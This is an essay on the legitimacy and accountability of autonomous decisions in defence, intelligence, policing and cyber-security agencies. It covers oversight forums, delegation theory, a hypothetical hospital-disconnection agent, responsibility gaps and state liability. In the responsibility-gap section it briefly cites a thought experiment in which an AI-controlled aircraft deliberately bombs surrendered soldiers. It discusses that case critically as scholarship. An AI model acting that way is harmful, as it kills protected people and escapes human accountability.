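# Legitimacy and Accountability of Autonomous Decisions in Government Security Organisations

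## What security organisations let machines decide, and what defending a decision means

Armed forces, intelligence services, police forces, border agencies and government cyber-security centres use software to sort people, signals and objects, and they increasingly let the software act on the result. A decision is autonomous if it takes effect without a person approving that particular case, even if people set the limits beforehand. In decision support, which is a more cautious use, the software produces an output and a person weighs it before deciding. In either case, a legislature, a court, an auditor, the public or the person affected may later want an explanation.

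AI is already part of military operations. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that US Central Command, which directs American forces in the Middle East, used Anthropic's AI model Claude in Operation Epic Fury through Palantir's Maven Smart System platform. The Pentagon is also setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the American military's drone programmes under one headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports a target of 1 October 2027 for its initial operational capability. Such a command needs authorisation by statute, but the officials in charge wrote that the defense secretary can delegate existing authorities if Congress does not legislate. The question of who authorised the machines therefore arises before any of their decisions are reviewed.

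### The organisations and their decisions

A security organisation is a public body whose main task is defence, intelligence, policing, border control or the protection of networks. *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), a White House directive on AI, applies to a similar group, the "national security enterprise". This comprises the Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense), the intelligence agencies, and other agencies that use national security systems or otherwise have a national security role. The last group can include defence-adjacent agencies, which sit outside the armed forces but do related work, such as a border agency or a cyber-security centre. Defence contractors are also defence-adjacent, but the definition excludes them because they are not agencies, even though a contractor's engineers may have set the threshold that determined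 a decision.

The decisions range from routine checks to the use of lethal force. At a border, software can compare a passenger's record with a watch list or risk profile and flag the traveller for questioning. An intelligence service chooses whom to watch, and may let software rank the candidates. A cyber-security centre isolates a network when its traffic resembles an attack, which can also cut off a hospital. Armed forces nominate a target (put a person or object forward for attack) and then engage it (use force). The US Department of Defense runs computer vision over thousands of hours of drone footage to find threatening activity and ultimately potential targets, according to Just Security's *The Double Black Box*.

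Some mistakes in these decisions are more serious than others. A traveller who misses a flight can usually take the next one, and an engineer can reconnect a hospital that has been cut off, but nobody can reverse a strike. Surveillance falls somewhere in between, and the predictions behind it may be weak. Blanchard and Taddeo (2023) reviewed the literature in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence for Intelligence Analysis* and found commentators mostly pessimistic that AI can predict events below the level of whole populations. A service that picks out one person is working below that level.

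### Four arrangements of human and machine

In intelligence analysis, software typically advises human analysts by filtering bulk data, looking for connections and flagging items for them to review. Blanchard and Taddeo cite a neural network that searched satellite images of some 35,000 square miles of southeastern China for surface-to-air missile sites. It matched the 90 per cent accuracy of human analysts and worked eighty times faster. An analyst still decides what a site means. But when software filters the data first, the analyst sees only what it lets through. Discarding an item is in effect an autonomous decision, because no person approved leaving it out.

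Elsewhere, a person approves each case. The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines a weapon as semi-autonomous if it engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The weapon may still find, track and rank potential targets and time the shot. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* explains that this roughly matches what academic writers call a human "in the loop". Its example is Anduril's Altius drone. The company's chief executive said in 2023 that the drone identifies a potential target and the operator makes the final decision.

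Sometimes there is no time for a person to approve a decision, only to veto it. When a salvo of missiles approaches a base, an operator-supervised weapon picks out the missiles and fires, while the operator watches and can stop it (a human "on the loop"). The decision is autonomous because the weapon fires if the operator does nothing. The Department of Defense exempts such weapons from its senior review for autonomous systems when they defend bases or vehicles against objects.

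Since the early 1990s, the Israeli Harpy drone has been able to detect and attack enemy radar emitters by itself, within limits people set beforehand on where it is sent and what it may hit. American policy requires such a weapon to finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else break off or request further input. As a commentary in War on the Rocks points out, the policy does not prohibit any type of autonomous weapon outright. The commentary also rejects terms such as "human in the loop", arguing that even conventional weapons lack continuous human oversight and that people exercise judgment when they authorise force before deployment.

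That position is reasonable as long as the situation stays the same. Just Security's analysis of the definitions describes a case where it changes. A brigade sends a drone swarm against a particular tank formation that reconnaissance spotted twenty minutes earlier, and by the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered. It is unclear whether the original approval covers a search for the individual tanks, or whether the commander would answer for what the swarm then did.

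The hardware also does not determine which arrangement applies. The Altius can execute a whole mission alone, and Anduril has marketed it with an operator on the loop, but in the field an operator has reportedly approved each engagement. An outsider would need the operating rules and the audit trail, the stored record used to reconstruct a decision, to establish which arrangement was in use on a given day.

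Autonomy may also lie outside the weapon. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, treats the software that fuses sensor feeds and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. A person may approve every strike on a list this software compiled, but the value of that approval depends partly on automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other information shows it is wrong. The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 excludes cyberspace capabilities and anything that is not a weapon system, so it does not cover a tool that isolates networks or a program that ranks people for surveillance. In June 2026 the White House ordered an update to the directive within 90 days. Its memorandum calls for "controllability", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. A veto would meet that standard, and perhaps a correction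 after the event would too.

### Giving an account, and to whom

Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, gives a widely used definition of accountability in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). He describes a relationship between an actor, who must explain and justify conduct, and a forum, which can question and judge it. The cyber-security centre that cut off a hospital, for example, must first tell the forum what its software did, under which settings and why. The forum must then be able to question the centre, for instance about why nobody telephoned the hospital. Finally, the forum passes judgement, and the centre may face consequences such as a formal penalty, bad publicity or a veto on further use. The consequences need only be possible, and a body other than the forum may impose them. For example, an audit office may expose a failure, after which parliament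 presses the minister, and the minister presses the head of the agency.

Transparency, participation and control are all valuable, but they fail this test. An agency that publishes a list of its algorithms is being transparent, but no particular forum has to examine the list. Consulting the public beforehand is a form of participation. An off switch gives control without obliging anyone to explain.

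Officials often use the word "accountability" loosely. Bovens, in *Two Concepts of Accountability*, distinguishes accountability as a virtue, a quality for which people praise an organisation, from accountability as a mechanism by which a forum can call it to account. The American memorandum of 2026 has elements of both. It keeps commanders and agency heads "responsible and accountable" for lawful use of AI, but creates no right enforceable in court. The directive that Nguyen and Horowitz assess in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* places accountability in the military chain of command, not with external regulators. A superior officer can be a forum in Bovens's sense, so this arrangement provides some accountability, but the same officer may have ordered the system's use. Gaskarth, in *Accountability and Intelligence*, makes the same objection to relying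 on British ministers, who set the policy that they would have to question.

Outside the chain of command, Bovens distinguishes five kinds of forum. For a security body they look roughly like this:

| Kind of forum | Who it is | What it mainly asks |
|---|---|---|
| Political | Legislatures and their committees, ministers, voters, the press | Was the policy right, and who was in charge of it? |
| Legal | Civil, criminal and administrative courts | Did the organisation keep within the law? |
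| Administrative | Audit offices, inspectors general, ombudsmen, review boards | Did it follow procedure, keep records and spend money properly? |
| Professional | Peers and disciplinary bodies of lawyers, engineers or police officers | Did the individual meet the standards of the profession? |
| Social | Affected people, advocacy groups, the wider public | How did it treat the people concerned? |

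These forums apply different criteria and can reach different verdicts on the same conduct, which Bovens calls the problem of many eyes. Social forums are the weakest because they often cannot impose consequences. An affected person usually gets further through a court or an ombudsman.

Just Security's essay on the double black box adds whistleblowers, government lawyers, foreign allies and technology companies as possible checks on secret uses of AI. Allies and companies have leverage because the government needs their help, but it generally owes them no explanation, so they can exert pressure but are not quite forums. Companies have less leverage than before because the 2026 memorandum requires agencies to end contracts with firms that repeatedly act against its policies, including the policy that no vendor may be able to switch off a system the military depends on.

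### Lawful, legitimate, accepted

A decision is lawful if the organisation had the power to make it and kept to the conditions on that power. *Accountability and oversight in the Dutch intelligence and security domains* (2024) gives the example of the Dutch intelligence service AIVD, which may request airline passenger data from customs when it has permission to investigate a terrorism suspect. The service may not use this power for other purposes, such as vetting somebody for a security clearance, however useful the data might be.

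Normative legitimacy is the rightfulness of a decision, which may come from who authorised it (input legitimacy), how it was made (throughput legitimacy) or what it achieved (output legitimacy). Perceived legitimacy is people's belief that the decision was rightful. Acceptance is weaker than belief, since people may raise no objection to a decision because they are resigned to it or have never heard of it.

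An operation can be lawful even when outsiders have no means of judging whether it was right. British services need a ministerial warrant for intrusive surveillance at home, but abroad they can work under authorisations that cover a whole class of operations. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee found that not all the agencies kept detailed records of what they did under these authorisations. Gaskarth sees a related risk in giving judges more say over warrants. This has strengthened accountability, but it can also lead to legal questions displacing political and ethical ones. Judges must still consider some of the ethics when they weigh necessity and proportionality.

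Public trust in a security organisation cannot replace a defence of its decisions. The White House calls the US military one of the most trusted institutions in American life. That may well be true, but it describes what people believe about the institution, and hardly anyone has a view on a classified targeting rule.

### What separates a security body from a benefits office

When a benefits office refuses a claim, it normally tells the claimant by letter. The claimant lives under the same law as the officials and has time to appeal. Security work differs in its secrecy, its speed, its adversaries and the people it affects.

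Secrecy obstructs the informing step. The "double black box" in Just Security's title is an opaque algorithm inside a classified process, so outsiders cannot see the decision and insiders may not understand why the system recommended it. An agency can still give an account to people with clearance, inside what Gaskarth calls the "ring of secrecy". In Britain, however, that account normally comes from the head of the agency, and the government refused to let the Intelligence and Security Committee question middle and lower ranks about the war on terror. This is a serious handicap when the decision was a machine's, because the person who knows the settings is probably not the head. Secrecy also makes it harder to check whether the account is true.

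Speed mostly affects human approval before the system acts. No operator can study each missile in a salvo, and Just Security's essay warns that American and foreign cyber tools might clash and escalate to armed conflict without any human deciding on it. Speed is a poor excuse for not explaining a decision afterwards, because accountability takes place mainly after the fact, as *An Interactionist View of Accountability* also holds. But the explanation shifts from the individual case to the system's limits, its testing and the choice to deploy it.

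Benefits offices have to deal with fraud, but security bodies face hostile states that study them for weaknesses. The Department of Defense lists jamming, spoofing and decoys among the causes of weapon failure, and an enemy who knows what the software looks for can hide it or fake it. This is a good reason to withhold detection rules from the public, but a much weaker reason to conceal who authorised a system or whether anyone tested it. There is also no obvious reason to withhold this information from a court or committee that can keep it secret.

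The people affected may be foreigners, who have no vote and often less protection. The American memorandum refers to the privacy of "American citizens", and Gaskarth finds that standards in both Britain and the United States depend on where an operation takes place and against whom. Bulk collection covers innocent people as well as suspects, and some never learn of the surveillance, so they cannot complain about it.

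Decisions have these four features to different degrees. A traveller whom an officer takes aside knows that something has happened, and a hospital notices at once that its network is down. In such cases the organisation could often give those affected at least an outline of its reasons, and a blanket claim of secrecy looks weak. Covert surveillance is a harder case, as is a strike abroad, where the affected person may be dead.

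### What each kind of evidence can settle

Theories of legitimacy and responsibility provide a standard for judging decisions, but they cannot show that any agency meets it. Written rules show what governments ask of their agencies and whom they exempt, but not whether anyone follows the rules. Comparing oversight bodies helps to establish who may ask questions and how directly they may ask about a particular operation.

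Court rulings settle whether a decision was lawful, but only in disputes that somebody knew enough to bring, so cases involving covert surveillance or foreign targets are underrepresented. Auditors can find out whether an armed force knows how many AI systems it uses and whether its records would allow anyone to reconstruct a decision, though complete records do not show that the decision was good. Experiments test whether human reviewers catch a machine's errors and what makes the public believe a decision was rightful, usually with participants who are under no real threat. Inquiries trace a single failure through an organisation in great detail. Because they begin from cases that went wrong, they are a poor guide to how often the same system went right.

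## Theories of when an automated public decision is legitimate

Scholars of automated government mostly have benefits offices, tax authorities and licensing bodies in mind. *Artificial Intelligence Accountability of Public Administration*, a survey of American law and practice, leaves out national security and defence agencies because different concerns and legal frameworks apply to them. The theories still offer a standard for security organisations, but many of the theories' remedies assume that the public can observe how decisions are made.

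### Input, throughput and output

The political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished input from output legitimacy in his work on the European Union, and Vivien Schmidt added throughput legitimacy for the process between the two. Meijer, Grimmelikhuijsen and Bovens (2021), in *De legitimiteit van het algoritmisch bestuur* ("The legitimacy of algorithmic government"), apply all three to algorithms. In their account, an algorithm's input legitimacy depends on how well democratic processes have carried citizens' preferences into its design and use. Its throughput legitimacy depends on how closely the way it reaches its results meets the requirements of democratic and legal institutions, such as clear rules and checks on the people who apply them. Its output legitimacy depends on how far the results serve values that citizens consider important. Scharpf's example of output legitimacy was the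 European Union's contribution to peace and security. Security organisations often defend themselves similarly, by pointing to attacks they prevented.

A system can meet one standard of legitimacy and fail another. In Roermond, Dutch police experimented with sensors and algorithms that flagged suspicious patterns of movement, using information such as a car's type and country of origin. If the software rated a vehicle as high-risk, the police received an alert and could stop it. Amnesty International objected that the system mainly led to discrimination against people from Eastern Europe and that the law gave too little protection. Even if the stops caught many offenders, an innocent driver could still be left without an explanation of why officers had picked out that car.

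When writers in this field call a decision legitimate, they do not always say whether they mean that it is rightful or that people believe it is. Meijer and colleagues define legitimacy broadly as an internalised willingness to obey, which is a matter of belief, but an analyst could apply most of their criteria without asking anyone's opinion. Abiri (2026) uses the word to mean perceived legitimacy throughout *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, and argues that a system can perform well and still lack it. Researchers can measure perceived legitimacy by experiment, but the defenders of a secret programme have to show that it is rightful.

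### Six threats and the remedies for them

Grimmelikhuijsen and Meijer identify six threats to legitimacy in *Legitimacy of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2022) and argue that no single remedy will address them all. In their earlier Dutch article with Bovens, they find two threats to each kind of legitimacy and match each threat with an institutional response.

On the input side, elected representatives may lose control of decisions. Developers make many politically relevant choices without noticing, which the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig summed up as "code is law". Ministers and members of parliament often know too little about the technology to ask the right questions, suppliers keep the workings of commercial products secret, and a system that keeps learning can drift from the rules parliament approved. Meijer and colleagues want parliament to have expert staff, and they want officials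 to recognise sensitive design choices and take them to politicians. They would allow commercial algorithms only if their workings are completely clear, and would require learning systems to show how their rules have changed.

Citizens may also have no direct say. Dutch planning law lets anyone comment on a building scheme, but authorities tend to treat an algorithm as a technical detail, so they never consider public participation. The response is to involve citizens or campaign groups in design and monitoring. Publishing the code, as happened with the Dutch contact-tracing app CoronaMelder, can help those with the skills to read it.

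Throughput legitimacy suffers when automated decisions fall short of proper procedure. Technical experts with limited legal knowledge have to turn legal requirements into code, and some requirements are too ambiguous for anyone to translate. Combining datasets that agencies collected for other purposes can also invade privacy, even by identifying people in anonymised data. To address these problems, the paper recommends a legal test before use, a data protection impact assessment (which European law often requires anyway) and an outside supervisor who can take up complaints.

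Weak checks and balances are the other procedural threat. Often neither the official who uses an algorithm nor the body that reviews the official can see the algorithm's decision rules. It then becomes unclear who is responsible among users, developers, trainers and data owners, a problem philosophers call the responsibility gap. Meijer and colleagues call for more transparency about reasons, rules and data, and for a clear statement of who is responsible for which part.

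One threat to output is that the algorithm may not be worth having. Agencies sometimes follow a trend without hard evidence that a system works, and its effects can change over time. A compulsory cost-benefit analysis and periodic audits are meant to catch these problems. The last threat is harmful results, including bias and the loss of human contact. The article recommends including critics in the design team, assessing the system's impact before it is introduced, and giving people a legal right to reach a person who can reconsider the decision.

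This checklist is useful, but it doesn't show how to weigh the three kinds of legitimacy against each other. It gives an agency head who has prevented attacks with an unauthorised system no way to decide whether the success makes up for the missing mandate. Among the remedies, open code and citizen participation require that the public be able to observe the system, whereas a legal test or an audit requires only that the agency give one competent outsider access.

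### Choosing the outcome by setting the parameters

In *The legitimacy gap of algorithmic decision-making in the public sector* (2021), Pascal König and Georg Wenzelburger describe a deeper problem that they think fairness, transparency and the other usual proposals of AI ethics do not address. According to Prien's summary for their research group, *New article on the legitimacy gap of algorithmic decision-making*, the gap arises because designers can obtain particular outcomes by changing the decision parameters in advance. This undermines the claim that the decision rests on knowledge, on which the legitimacy of administration has traditionally depended.

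A small calculation makes this concrete. Suppose, hypothetically, that a government cyber-security centre runs an agent (software that acts on its own conclusions) which estimates the probability *p* that attackers have compromised a hospital's network. Let *A* be the extra harm if the centre leaves a compromised hospital connected, and *D* the harm if it cuts off a sound one. Cutting the hospital off gives the lower expected harm when

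*pA* > (1 − *p*)*D*, that is, when *p* > *D*/(*A* + *D*).

If the designers consider a missed compromise nine times as bad as a needless disconnection, the agent should act whenever *p* exceeds 10 per cent. If they consider the two equally bad, it should wait for 50 per cent. At the 10 per cent threshold, about nine in ten disconnections that only just qualify will cut off uncompromised hospitals, even if the agent's probabilities are perfectly accurate. The designers can run the agent on last year's traffic, count the hospitals it would have cut off, and adjust the ratio until the number looks acceptable. Although these data can improve the estimate of *p*, they don't establish that nine to one is the right ratio.

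Human administration has a version of this problem, since a minister can tell officials to be strict or lenient. A duty officer deciding at night also has some ratio in mind, but nobody can inspect it. With software, someone at least has to write the ratio down, which helps a reviewer who has access to it. Closing the gap requires someone with a mandate to choose the ratio.

König and Wenzelburger's remedy is to involve stakeholders in choosing and designing such systems, with support from a critical civil society, journalists and a population that understands algorithms. In a companion article, they argue that democratic politics involves a kind of learning that is incompatible with algorithmic optimisation. One difference is that an optimiser gets better at pursuing a target, while voters and parliaments can also reconsider the target. In a security organisation, journalists and most stakeholders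 will not see the system's parameters, so their remedy needs a substitute.

### Expertise and deference

*The Automated Administrative State* (Calo and Citron, 2021) argues that an agency weakens its claim to power and judicial deference when it hands its decisions to software that its officials can neither explain nor adjust. The US Constitution gives the power to legislate to Congress, but courts let Congress pass much of it to agencies, as long as the statute contains an "intelligible principle" to guide them. They allow this because a few hundred legislators cannot master railways, disease control and nuclear energy and keep up with changes in each. Judges defer to agencies for much the same reason. Agencies' expertise, discretion and ability to adapt therefore justify both delegation and deference, and an agency that relies on such software gives these qualities up.

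Calo and Citron draw their evidence from lawsuits, many of them about benefits scandals. In one, Arkansas used software that cut disabled people's home care, and officials admitted that they did not know how it worked. Calo and Citron distinguish buying software from ordinary outsourcing, because a contractor can still be an expert who weighs a case and gives reasons, whereas an agency that buys software may end up with nobody in that role. Security organisations, which rely heavily on contractors, face the risks of both outsourcing and automated decisions.

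Calo and Citron acknowledge that most of their examples are from state agencies and that lawsuits presumably bring out the worst cases, though many similar cases may never reach court. They also accept that officials could become experts in their own systems, but two decades of evidence make them sceptical. They want agencies to adopt the technology only where it strengthens their expertise and flexibility. In 2024, the Supreme Court's decision in *Loper Bright* ended judges' deference to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes, so Calo and Citron's argument now matters mainly for findings of fact and technical judgement, such as whether a network was under attack.

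Coglianese and Lehr made the opposing case earlier. In *Regulating by Robot* (2017), they tested machine learning against American doctrines on delegation, due process, discrimination and transparency, and found that agencies could use it and still comply. A learning system needs an objective function, a mathematical statement of what it should maximise. On Calo and Citron's reading, Coglianese and Lehr conclude from this that delegation to an algorithm will always have an intelligible principle, and that it is safer than delegation to a private firm because an algorithm has no interests of its own. In *Transparency and Algorithmic Governance* (2018), Coglianese and Lehr argue that algorithmic government can meet legal and public demands for transparency, in part by explaining an algorithm's purpose, design and basic functioning. They expect technical progress to make such explanations easier.

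They also expect better decisions. In a short essay, Coglianese and Lehr (2017) list greater accuracy, less human bias and more efficiency among the benefits, but urge agencies to keep ways for officials to deal empathically with the public. Coglianese and Lai, in *Assessing Automated Administration*, point out that human officials also make well-documented errors, some of which have led to major tragedies. Critics of an automated system should therefore compare it with the officials an agency actually has.

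Calo and Citron doubt that a goal for a machine to maximise resembles a principle addressed to officials, and they accuse Coglianese and Lehr of confusing the legal test for delegation with the reasons behind it. The hospital calculation supports their first point. "Minimise expected harm" is an objective function, but it provides no guidance until somebody has decided how bad a needless disconnection is. A legislature or minister could decide that, but it cannot be derived mathematically.

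The two sides disagree less about reasons than they appear to. A legal reason connects a rule to a fact, but a score shows only that a case resembles earlier ones, and a general account of how a system works does not explain why it acted in one case. Where individual explanations are not feasible, Abiri suggests that authorities instead publish stable principles on what a system is for and what it will not do, write short, plain letters when the consequences are serious, and offer a predictable way to have a decision reconsidered. An agency can do all this if its staff understand the system well enough to explain and correct it. Calo and Citron complain that staff often do not, which a judge or auditor can check by questioning them.

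### Decisions that nobody may delegate

Engin and Hand (2025), in *The Non-Delegable Core*, hold that some functions must remain under human authority because democratic legitimacy requires it, however capable the machine. Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age*, place a decision in this non-delegable core if it determines fundamental rights, exercises coercive power, has irreversible consequences, or needs moral judgement that nobody can fully specify in advance. On this view, a person must take part in making such decisions, and supervising from a distance or reviewing them afterwards is not enough. Most serious decisions by armed forces, police and border agencies meet at least one of these conditions.

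Engin and colleagues distinguish answerability from accountability. Logs and audits can make a system answerable, since outsiders can inspect what it did, but accountability needs somebody whom a forum can sanction, remove or overrule. Authority must also run in an unbroken chain from the decision back to the people it represents. Engin and colleagues regard authorisation as a relationship between humans, so the chain cannot end in software, and having a second AI system review the first does not put a person at the end of it. They argue that better technology worsens the problem, because people become less able to meaningfully second-guess a system as it improves, and routinely deferring to it amounts to delegating the decision. They call this the accountability-capability paradox.

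One defence of automated decisions is that the people who wrote the rules have already made the decision. Engin and colleagues answer that core decisions are the ones that rules written in advance do not settle. They take more seriously the argument, which they credit to Coglianese and Lehr among others, that a well-designed algorithm can be more consistent than a bureaucracy and easier to inspect and contest. They accept that these gains improve what the system does, but argue that they leave open who is accountable for it.

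This argument gives too little weight to accuracy, which matters to the people affected by the decisions. If human officers wrongly cut off six hospitals in a hundred cases and the software only two, insisting on a human decision means that four more hospitals wrongly lose their connection. Their patients might well prefer the software. Engin and colleagues themselves write that a government fails the public if it declines to use a capable system that would materially improve outcomes. Consistency is a more doubtful benefit. Officers make scattered mistakes, but one wrong setting can cut off every hospital with the same equipment. Calo and Citron similarly say that agencies have exchanged the possibility of human bias for a guarantee of systemic bias. And when an agency keeps its error rates secret, outsiders cannot check its claim that the software is more accurate.

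The argument is weakest where it claims that accountability requires presence. Parliament can force out a minister over a system that the minister approved, even if the minister was absent when it acted. Presence makes the responsible person easier to identify, but the chain of authority can end in a person who was not present. The conditions also cover too many decisions if any one of them is sufficient. A traffic fine is coercive, and Meijer and colleagues mention fines among the decisions that Dutch authorities already automate on a mass scale. The claim is much more persuasive for decisions that are irreversible and also require judgement about the particular case, such as a planned strike on a person. Engin and colleagues leave the boundary in particular fields to later work.

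The theories also extend the core to patterns of decisions. When thousands of decisions are each minor and open to challenge but have a cumulative effect for which nobody is accountable, the theories require an institution that continuously monitors the pattern and has the power to correct it.

### A hypothetical case: a hospital cut off at night

In a hypothetical case, a cyber-security centre's agent detects traffic at 2.40 in the morning between a regional hospital and a server that a hostile group has used before. The agent estimates a 30 per cent probability that the hospital is compromised, which exceeds its 10 per cent threshold, so it disconnects the hospital from the network. Nobody approved this particular disconnection. Doctors can no longer open scans stored elsewhere, and ambulances divert to a hospital forty minutes away. The law allows the centre to isolate a network when this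 is necessary to prevent serious harm.

Parliament granted that power, but an engineer at a contractor chose the nine-to-one ratio used to set the threshold, and weekly retraining has since changed what the agent classifies as suspicious. Democratic control is therefore weak. The centre could restore some of it by having the minister decide the ratio and a committee with security clearance examine it in private. No one consulted the hospitals either. A hospital engineer could have warned the centre that orders to the blood bank run over the same connection.

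The decision's procedural legitimacy is also doubtful. Programmers turned "necessary" into a number, but a total disconnection based on a 30 per cent suspicion may not have been necessary if blocking one server would have been enough. The agent also inspects traffic that may contain patient data. Lawyers with clearance could have examined both points before deployment. Afterwards, the centre, the contractor and the supplier of the threat data may blame one another. Secrecy does not prevent naming one official who answers for the agent, or keeping an audit trail.

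An auditor judging the output would have to count needless disconnections as well as attacks stopped. A hostile group could also fake the signs of a compromise to trick the centre into shutting the hospital down, so a periodic audit should include staged attacks. An impact assessment could reveal uneven harm, since hospitals with outdated equipment may produce odd traffic and lose their connection more often. The night manager needs to be able to telephone somebody with the power to restore the line.

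Under Engin and colleagues' conditions, this decision belongs to the non-delegable core because it is coercive and a patient may die. But waking an officer could take twenty minutes, and ransomware may have encrypted the hospital's records by then. The centre could let the agent block the suspicious server at once, which is quick to reverse, and have an officer decide whether to cut off the rest. Some attacks would still spread before the officer decides, so the minister would have to accept that risk openly when approving the design.

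The civil remedies survive secrecy to different degrees:

| Remedy | What secrecy removes | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | The warning signs the agent looks for, its exact threshold, the sources of threat data | The fact that software may cut off hospitals without approval, the legal basis, the responsible official, and probably yearly totals of disconnections and errors |
| Participation | Open consultation on methods of detection | Advice from vetted hospital staff on which services must stay connected, and public debate about priorities |
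| Notice | Full reasons on the night | A message that the centre acted, under which power, and whom to call, with fuller reasons for vetted staff |
| Appeal | An open hearing on all the evidence | Reconsideration by an officer within minutes, and later review by a judge or supervisor who can read the audit trail |

There can be no warning or hearing before the agent acts, mainly because it must act quickly. A warning might also tip off an attacker who is reading the hospital's messages.

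The American No-Fly List, which keeps people off commercial aircraft, gives some idea of how these remedies work in practice. Calo and Citron report that crude matching of similar names flagged thousands of people, including toddlers and military veterans. The government would neither confirm that someone was on the list nor explain why. In 2008 a federal appeals court held that a trial court could review a listing, noting that there might be no administrative record. In 2014 another federal court found that the procedures violated due process, ordered new ones that would not endanger national security, and required the government to tell the plaintiffs whether they were listed. Court review was therefore possible despite the secrecy, and it restored a little of the notice people had been denied, but only after years of litigation. That is far too slow for a hospital, which needs to be able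 to reach the officer by telephone.

These travellers could at least go to court, because they knew they had been turned away at an airport. People under covert surveillance don't know about it, so only a committee, supervisor or auditor with access to the files can ask why the software selected them.

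## Theories of who is responsible when no person made the decision

A committee with access to the files may find that software picked out the wrong person even though every official followed the rules. No official chose that person, and perhaps none could have predicted the choice. Philosophers disagree about whether anybody is responsible in such a case, while lawyers ask more narrowly whether anybody is guilty of a crime or owes compensation.

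### The argument for a responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) argues that if someone uses a candle properly and still burns down the house, the user is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. An instruction manual, even an unwritten one, gives the user control by specifying what the product will do. A machine that keeps learning after delivery has no complete manual. Matthias imagines a lift system that learns an office tower's traffic by trial and error and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour. The maker may be able to prove that waiting times will approach an optimum, but could not have foreseen this particular wait. Because the system learns by making errors, nobody can eliminate them all.

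Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, takes the problem to war. An aircraft controlled by AI deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It made no targeting error and had its reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much. Together, the two papers give the following argument:

1. It is just to hold a person responsible for an outcome only if that person had enough control over it, which includes knowing the relevant facts and being able to act differently.
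2. Nobody who designs or deploys a sufficiently autonomous machine can predict or control everything it does.
3. For some of the harm it causes, it would therefore be unjust to hold any of these people responsible.
4. The machine cannot be responsible either, because nobody can punish a thing that does not suffer.
5. For some harm, then, nobody is responsible.
6. It is wrong to fight with a weapon if there is typically nobody who can justly answer for the deaths it causes.
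7. It is therefore wrong to use such weapons in war.

The first three steps come from Matthias, who thinks society cannot do without learning machines and so wants morality and law to deal with the responsibility gap. Sparrow adds the remaining steps. He compares programmers to parents, who are not responsible for what their children do after leaving home. He considers docking a machine's wages or destroying it, but argues that neither would be punishment unless the machine could suffer in a way that moved people to pity or remorse. Such a machine would be a moral person, and sending it to die would be as bad as sending a soldier. For the foreseeable future, he expects autonomous weapons to resemble child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them but are too immature to take the blame. He bases step 6 on respect for the enemy, because an army that kills people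 without anyone accepting responsibility treats them like vermin.

Step 2 is open to challenge because it does not specify what somebody has to predict. The lift's maker cannot predict its next error but can estimate how often errors will occur. Matthias replies that a statistic does not guarantee against error, but armies hold artillery officers responsible for firing without any such guarantee. The step also fits machines that learn during use much better than machines whose software is frozen and tested before deployment. Sparrow himself accepts that the autonomous weapons of 2007 were still comparable to other long-range weapons that may go astray.

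### The person who authorised deployment

One theory is that whoever sends an autonomous weapon into action accepts the risk and is therefore responsible. According to Sparrow, armed forces prefer this answer. He objects that an autonomous weapon, unlike a shell, chooses its own target, so at some point it becomes unfair to blame the commander for the choice. Blaming the commander anyway would satisfy the victims' claim to justice but wrong the commander.

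This objection works against blaming the commander for the massacre itself, but the commander also chose to use the weapon. An officer who sends a badly tested weapon into a crowded city is at fault from the moment of launch, even if by luck it harms nobody. People reason similarly about drunk drivers, who may be unable to control the car when they crash but could have decided not to drink.

If the officer had the weapon tested, chose an empty stretch of sea and set tight limits, and the weapon still sank a passenger ship, there may be nobody to blame. Matthias points out that society already lives with blameless accidents and spreads their cost through taxes and insurance. Sparrow also accepts that accidents happen in war, and he objects only to weapons that typically kill without anyone being responsible. Whether a weapon fits that description depends on how often it kills wrongly when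 everyone has taken proper care, a question that testing can partly answer but philosophy cannot settle.

### War torts: making the state pay

The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof focuses on what she calls the hard case, in which an autonomous weapon does something that looks like a war crime but nobody acted intentionally or recklessly. Her example in *War Torts* (2016) is a marine weapon that patrols an area for enemy warships and torpedoes a cruise ship. War crimes generally require intent or recklessness, so no court could convict anyone. Human Rights Watch (2015) similarly concluded that neither criminal nor civil law guarantees adequate accountability for the individuals involved. Crootof thinks a ban is unlikely and could do harm, because such weapons may prove more humane than soldiers. She proposes holding the state responsible instead.

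A tort is a civil wrong for which the victim can claim compensation. Crootof defines a war tort as a serious violation of the law of armed conflict for which a state is responsible. She wants states to be strictly liable for their autonomous weapons, meaning they would pay even if nobody was careless. If victims had to prove negligence, they would get no compensation for accidents whose cause they could not trace. Strict liability also gives a state a reason to use the weapon less often and more carefully. However, the deterrent may be weak if the treasury pays and the ministry that chose the weapon loses nothing.

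Much of the legal basis for holding states responsible already exists. Under articles that the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001, a state is responsible for conduct that is attributable to it and breaches an international obligation. Zigane (2026), in *What responsibility do states bear when using weapons based on artificial intelligence?*, explains that attribution is simple for armed forces, which are organs of the state, but harder when a state backs an armed group that uses AI. The International Court of Justice requires the state to have directed or enforced the violations, while the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted a role in organising, coordinating or planning the group's military actions as sufficient. Zigane prefers the second test because opaque software makes specific direction very hard to prove.

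The victim must still show a breach of the law, and an attack that kills civilians by mistake can be lawful. In *War Torts* (2022), a later article with the same main title, Crootof points out that nobody is liable for lawful, unintended harm, however many civilians it affects. She now proposes that states pay for lawful harm too, and *Implementing War Torts* (2023) works out the elements of a claim, possible defences and remedies. In *Frameworks for Accountability*, Abraham warns that borrowing from domestic tort law can make international law incoherent and unclear, and favours adapting tort principles to the features of warfare.

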